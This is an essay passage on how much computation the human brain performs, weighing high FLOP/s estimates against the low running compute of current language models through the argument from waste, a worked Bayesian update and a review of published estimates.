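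Adam Marblestone, another of Carlsmith's advisers, suggested that the brain may have all its neurons and synapses to make learning more likely to succeed. That would help explain why a trained machine can perform a skill with much less computation than a brain uses. But Carlsmith's range already counts every synapse, so Marblestone's suggestion isn't a reason to go above 10^17.

A more promising way to defend 10^21 would be to show that the brain adjusts something more numerous than synapses. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, suggested that it may tune its ion channels individually. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so computing how each should change could take much more arithmetic. Carlsmith acknowledges that this would raise his estimate and that nobody understands learning in the brain well enough to rule it out. But he doesn't think this ignorance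 alone is a reason to expect a larger number.

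## How far should success at low compute lower belief in a high estimate?

One working machine can disprove a claim about every machine. Suppose somebody holds that writing a working program takes at least 10^21 FLOP/s. Kimi K3.1 Pro writes working programs at 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so that claim is false, and nothing we later learn about neurons can rescue it. Three statements can't all be true:

- Any machine that does task T needs at least X FLOP/s.
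- This machine does task T.
- This machine uses less than X FLOP/s.

The third statement is simple arithmetic if the model's size is published. People can reasonably dispute the second, since high benchmark scores don't always carry over to real work. But a defender of the high estimate who disputes it has to say which task the model fails to do.

Defenders of a high estimate usually answer that it covers everything people do, which no machine does yet. But if human work were divided into a thousand tasks that each took 10^13 FLOP/s, doing them all at once would take only 10^16 FLOP/s. For the total to reach 10^21, at least one of the remaining tasks must need vastly more computation than anything machines have done so far.

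A model's failure at a task doesn't support a high estimate in the way that success would count against one, because the failure may not be due to too little compute. K3.1 Pro does many things that GPT-3 couldn't, with less arithmetic per token.

All of this concerns only the task claim, not what a brain uses or what it costs to simulate one.

### The argument from waste

To infer how much computation the brain uses from how much a task requires, we must also assume that a brain wouldn't use vastly more than its work requires. If a model does a job with 10^13 FLOP/s and a brain uses 10^21, the brain uses a hundred million times as much. Counting only the 6 percent of the cortex most associated with language reduces the ratio to six million.

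Natural selection would have favored avoiding such waste. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 watts, a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Cutting that by a tenth would free two watts for the rest of the body. If energy use rose in proportion to computation, a brain that did a hundred-millionth of the computation would use only a fifth of a microwatt.

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, rely on a similar premise in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They write that nature has "aggressively optimized" brains and that engineers seldom match long-evolved systems with ease, so early human-level AI might need more computation than a brain does. But they also estimate the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and their premise is now evidence against that estimate. If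 engineers seldom beat evolution, and they have done a job with 10^13 FLOP/s, then evolution probably didn't need 10^21 for the same job.

Evolution's handicaps probably make the brain somewhat wasteful. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith lists limits on the brain's volume, the size of the genome, and the speed and reliability of the brain's parts, as well as evolution's inability to redesign a brain from scratch. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a call-centre worker has to keep their vision, sense of smell and athletic reflexes running, while a machine could do the job without them. But even if the job used only a twentieth of the brain, this would explain a factor of 20, and the other handicaps would have to explain the remaining factor of five million.

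A better reply is that the extra computation may take the brain no extra energy. A program that simulates NMDA receptors has to calculate an exponential for each compartment thousands of times a second, but in the cell the magnesium ions simply move. The cell does use energy to keep its ions in the right places, but the amount doesn't depend on how much arithmetic a computer needs to predict them. Landauer's limit doesn't rule this out, since it applies to erased bits and not to FLOPs.

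This is a good reply to the claim that evolution would have removed the complexity, but it gives less support to the claim that the brain relies on it. Physics that requires no extra resources from a cell may also do nothing useful, like the physics of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict. In that case, the simulation claim could be true at 10^21 FLOP/s even though the brain-use claim is false. If the brain does use all that computation, it should be far better than a machine with 10^13 FLOP/s at something, most plausibly learning from little experience.

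In the online comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a critic whom Sanders addresses as Paul makes a related objection. He had seen no candidate for a useful task that requires so much computation inside each neuron and so little communication between neurons. At 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s and one spike per second, a neuron would do 20 billion FLOP for every spike it sends. Some tasks do fit this pattern, such as factoring a large number, but it would be surprising if thinking consisted mostly of them.

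### An update with numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much each claim should suffer. Let p be the probability of a high estimate before we look at the models' record. Let a be the probability of seeing that record if the estimate is right, and b the probability of seeing it if the estimate is wrong. The new probability is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Here, a high estimate means more than 10^21 FLOP/s, and the starting probability is 10 percent. In 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, Carlsmith put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at just under 10 percent, so the relevant evidence is what models have done since.

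For the task claim, suppose that a is 0.02 and b is 0.5. The second number isn't 1 because people might not have found the right programs by 2026 even if the tasks need little computation. The first isn't zero because the claim covers everything people do, and the tasks that models still fail at might be the ones that need 10^21. The result is

0.1 × 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.002 / 0.452, or about 0.4 percent.

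The record is less surprising under the brain-use claim, because a brain might use much more computation than the task needs. If a is 0.3 and b is still 0.5, the result is 0.03 / 0.48, or about 6 percent. The simulation claim stays at 10 percent because a and b are equal: how well a language model writes is not evidence about how much computation it takes to simulate ion channels.

The likelihoods are invented, and they carry the result. Only their ratio matters, so halving both would change nothing. The table keeps b at 0.5 and varies the other two numbers:

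| Probability of the record if the high estimate is right | Starting at 10 percent | Starting at 40 percent | Starting at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 percent | 2.6 percent | 26 percent |
| 0.1 | 2.2 percent | 12 percent | 64 percent |
| 0.3 | 6 percent | 29 percent | 84 percent |
| 0.45 | 9 percent | 38 percent | 89 percent |

The 40 percent column is plausible, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave about that probability to human-level AI needing 10^22 FLOP/s or more, although they were referring to the first such systems rather than the most efficient possible. Someone who started at 90 percent, perhaps persuaded by the single-neuron argument, could accept every likelihood in the brain-use example and still believe the high estimate.

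The 0.3 deserves a closer look, because the argument from waste is hidden inside it. Suppose the brain does rely on more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Either the task really needs that much, and the record had a probability of 0.02, or the brain uses more than it has to, and the record had a probability of 0.5. If q is the probability that the task needs it, given that the brain uses it, then

a = 0.02 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q).

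Setting *a* to 0.3 gives a *q* of about 0.42. A reader who expects evolution to avoid wasting resources might set *q* to 0.9, which makes *a* about 0.07 and lowers the probability of the brain-use claim from 10 percent to 1.5 percent. A reader who thinks cellular physics takes no extra resources might set *q* to 0.1, and the probability would fall only to 9 percent. Most of the disagreement about the brain-use claim is therefore about *q*, which depends on facts about evolution and cells that better language models won't reveal.

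Strictly speaking, the two claims shouldn't both start at 10 percent. The task claim implies the brain-use claim, so the brain-use claim must be at least as probable. If q is 0.42 and the task claim starts at 10 percent, the brain-use claim should start at 24 percent, and the same record lowers it to 16 percent.

An estimate of 10^18 needs a separate calculation with a higher starting probability, because Carlsmith leaves nearly half of his probability for needing more than 10^15. The record is also less surprising if 10^18 is right, because a large team of agents can come within a factor of ten of it. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.5, the probability of the task claim falls from 25 percent to 12 percent, which is a real reduction but far from a refutation.

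Repeating the update for each new model would be a mistake, because ten models with similar designs and much the same training text are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Ten updates with likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.5 would lower the probability of the brain-use claim from 10 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Success at a new kind of task should count for more than another model's success at an old one.

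### Who draws which conclusion

Some people took GPT-3 as support for low estimates of the brain's computing power. In a 2023 forum discussion of whether GPT-3's compute matched the brain's by coincidence, one reply put the brain's productive computation at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. GPT-3 needed about 10^12 FLOP per token, so at one token per second it used two or three orders of magnitude less compute than this estimate for the brain. The writer found it unsurprising that human-like abilities had begun to appear at around that level, and expected the trend to continue as models approached the brain's compute. The writer had given this idea about even odds in 2017 and had since become much more confident in it.

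It is reasonable to lower belief in a high estimate, because someone who believed an estimate of 10^21 would have expected very little from a machine with a billionth of that computing power. But capability and running compute are less closely matched than they seemed in 2023, because models have become far more capable without needing running compute closer to the brain's.

In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern draws a similar conclusion from the timing of AI progress. Hans Moravec had forecast decades earlier that computing power would become cheap enough for insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first sub-human ones in the 2020s, and Gwern writes that these forecasts "are holding up". In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, an estimate seven orders of magnitude higher than Moravec's 10^14 puts the date 25 to 45 years later, so the accuracy of his forecasts favours the lower figure. The evidence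 would be stronger if "sub-human" were less vague.

Other writers infer from the complexity of single neurons that AI falls short of the brain. In *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (Nautilus, 2021), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies concludes from the Jerusalem group's first surrogate that each cortical neuron may be like a deep network of five to eight layers. If so, he writes, the brain can compute much more than people had thought, and simulating it at a biological level will take staggering resources. He calls this bad news for researchers like himself who hope to model human minds on machines.

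Nothing language models have done refutes Davies's point about simulation, but the article's headline compares computing power, and a reader could easily take it to mean that AI must lag in ability until it catches up in FLOP/s. The article came out before GPT-4, but the inference has persisted. The Jerusalem group's 2025 review still describes the brain's abilities as far beyond those of artificial systems. Yasemin Saplakoglu's Quanta Magazine article *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) more modestly argues that people could improve AI by learning from the brain's varied cells and complex networks. That could be true whatever the brain's FLOP/s.

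Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the most explicit use of a high estimate. They start from the 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra used and make two corrections:

- A factor of about 1,000 for the complexity of neurons, because the surrogate for one cell had about a thousand units.
- A factor of about 100 for timing, because a neuron that fires once a second could fire a hundred times, and has to compute whether to do so.

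This gives 10^20 to 10^21. At $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100, they calculated that this much computing power would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They were asking when AI could do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, and the brain estimate made that point look very far away.

They didn't treat the estimate as a requirement, though. They spread their probability evenly over ten ranges, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more, and gave a 16 percent chance that running costs would fall far enough by 2043. If that happened, they were at least 99 percent sure it would be because AI needed far less computation than a brain. This is a sensible way to hold a high estimate of the brain's computation without claiming that the brain's tasks require that much. Even so, they gave the lowest range only a tenth of the probability, and K3.1 Pro runs at less than a hundredth of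 that range's upper limit. Running continuously, one copy produces about 277,000 tokens an hour, which cost $2.77 at Moonshot's price. The cost of computation is not what keeps K3.1 Pro from doing nearly all valuable work.

A critic raised this objection in the comments on the essay in 2023, when the evidence was weaker. He argued that, by the essay's figures, matching the visual cortex should take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet machines already matched people on a range of perceptual tests. He also pointed to robots that walked and grasped objects using controllers that, by those figures, should have been less capable than a worm. Sanders replied that he and his co-author had never believed that AI must simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already vastly better than people at some tasks. He thereby gave up the task claim for those tasks but kept the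 brain-use claim.

Recent work that needs an estimate of the brain's computing power mostly stays near Carlsmith's. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) uses 10^15 FLOP/s to help estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world's chips could run, with caveats about translating brains into FLOP/s. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* also starts from 10^15 FLOP/s, then corrects it upward. Both took the number from Carlsmith, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of it.

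*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives its estimate of 10^16 a margin of error of one order of magnitude either way. It also acknowledges that counting what dendrites do would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with that margin.

The argument from waste gives these researchers little reason to adopt a lower estimate. Six percent of 10^15 FLOP/s is 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about four times what K3.1 Pro uses at full speed, and nobody would be surprised if the brain were that inefficient.

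### Has anyone lowered a high estimate?

No clear case has come to light of someone who held a high estimate and lowered it because of what language models can do. The nearest thing is a remark by Sanders in the same comments, some months after GPT-4 appeared. He wrote that he could be "pretty easily persuaded to go a bit lower" and gave three possible reasons:

- A neuron's maximum firing rate overstates how much information it sends, which might be worth a factor of ten.
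- A smaller network might imitate a neuron just as well, but nobody had found one.
- It may take many artificial units to imitate a synapse, but it probably also takes many synapses to imitate one artificial unit.

All three are about neurons rather than what AI had achieved. Spieler and colleagues supplied the smaller network that same year. It needs about 1/200 of the first surrogate's computation, which would lower the range from 10^20 to 10^21 to 5 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^18. Neither Allyn-Feuer nor Sanders appears to have published a new figure since.

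Anders Sandberg had distanced himself from the highest figures long before GPT-3. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), he explains that he used 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s in a 2009 post "just to be on the safe side". He was responding to an argument that a computer equivalent to a brain would need 10 terawatts. At 25 nanojoules per operation, that implies 4 × 10^20 operations per second, and Sandberg objected that one can get any energy requirement by choosing the number of operations. Someone who chose a number to be safe, or to estimate the computing power a simulation would need, has no reason to withdraw it when a language model succeeds at a hard task.

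Cotra moved her AI forecast earlier after 2020, but not because of her estimate of the brain's computing power. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast originally centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. The retrospective attributes the error mainly to her forecast for algorithms. She and a colleague, Tom Davidson, had expected the effective compute behind AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Putting the faster growth into Davidson's version of the model gives a date of about 2030, with no change to the brain estimate.

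The figures people quote seem to have fallen. Sandberg reports that AI Impacts found a median of 10^18, the bottom of the high range, among the published estimates it had collected by 2015. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the range in the literature in 2026 at 10^15 to 10^17. However, the two surveys didn't cover the same estimates, and Carlsmith's report came out between them, so language models may have had little to do with the decline.
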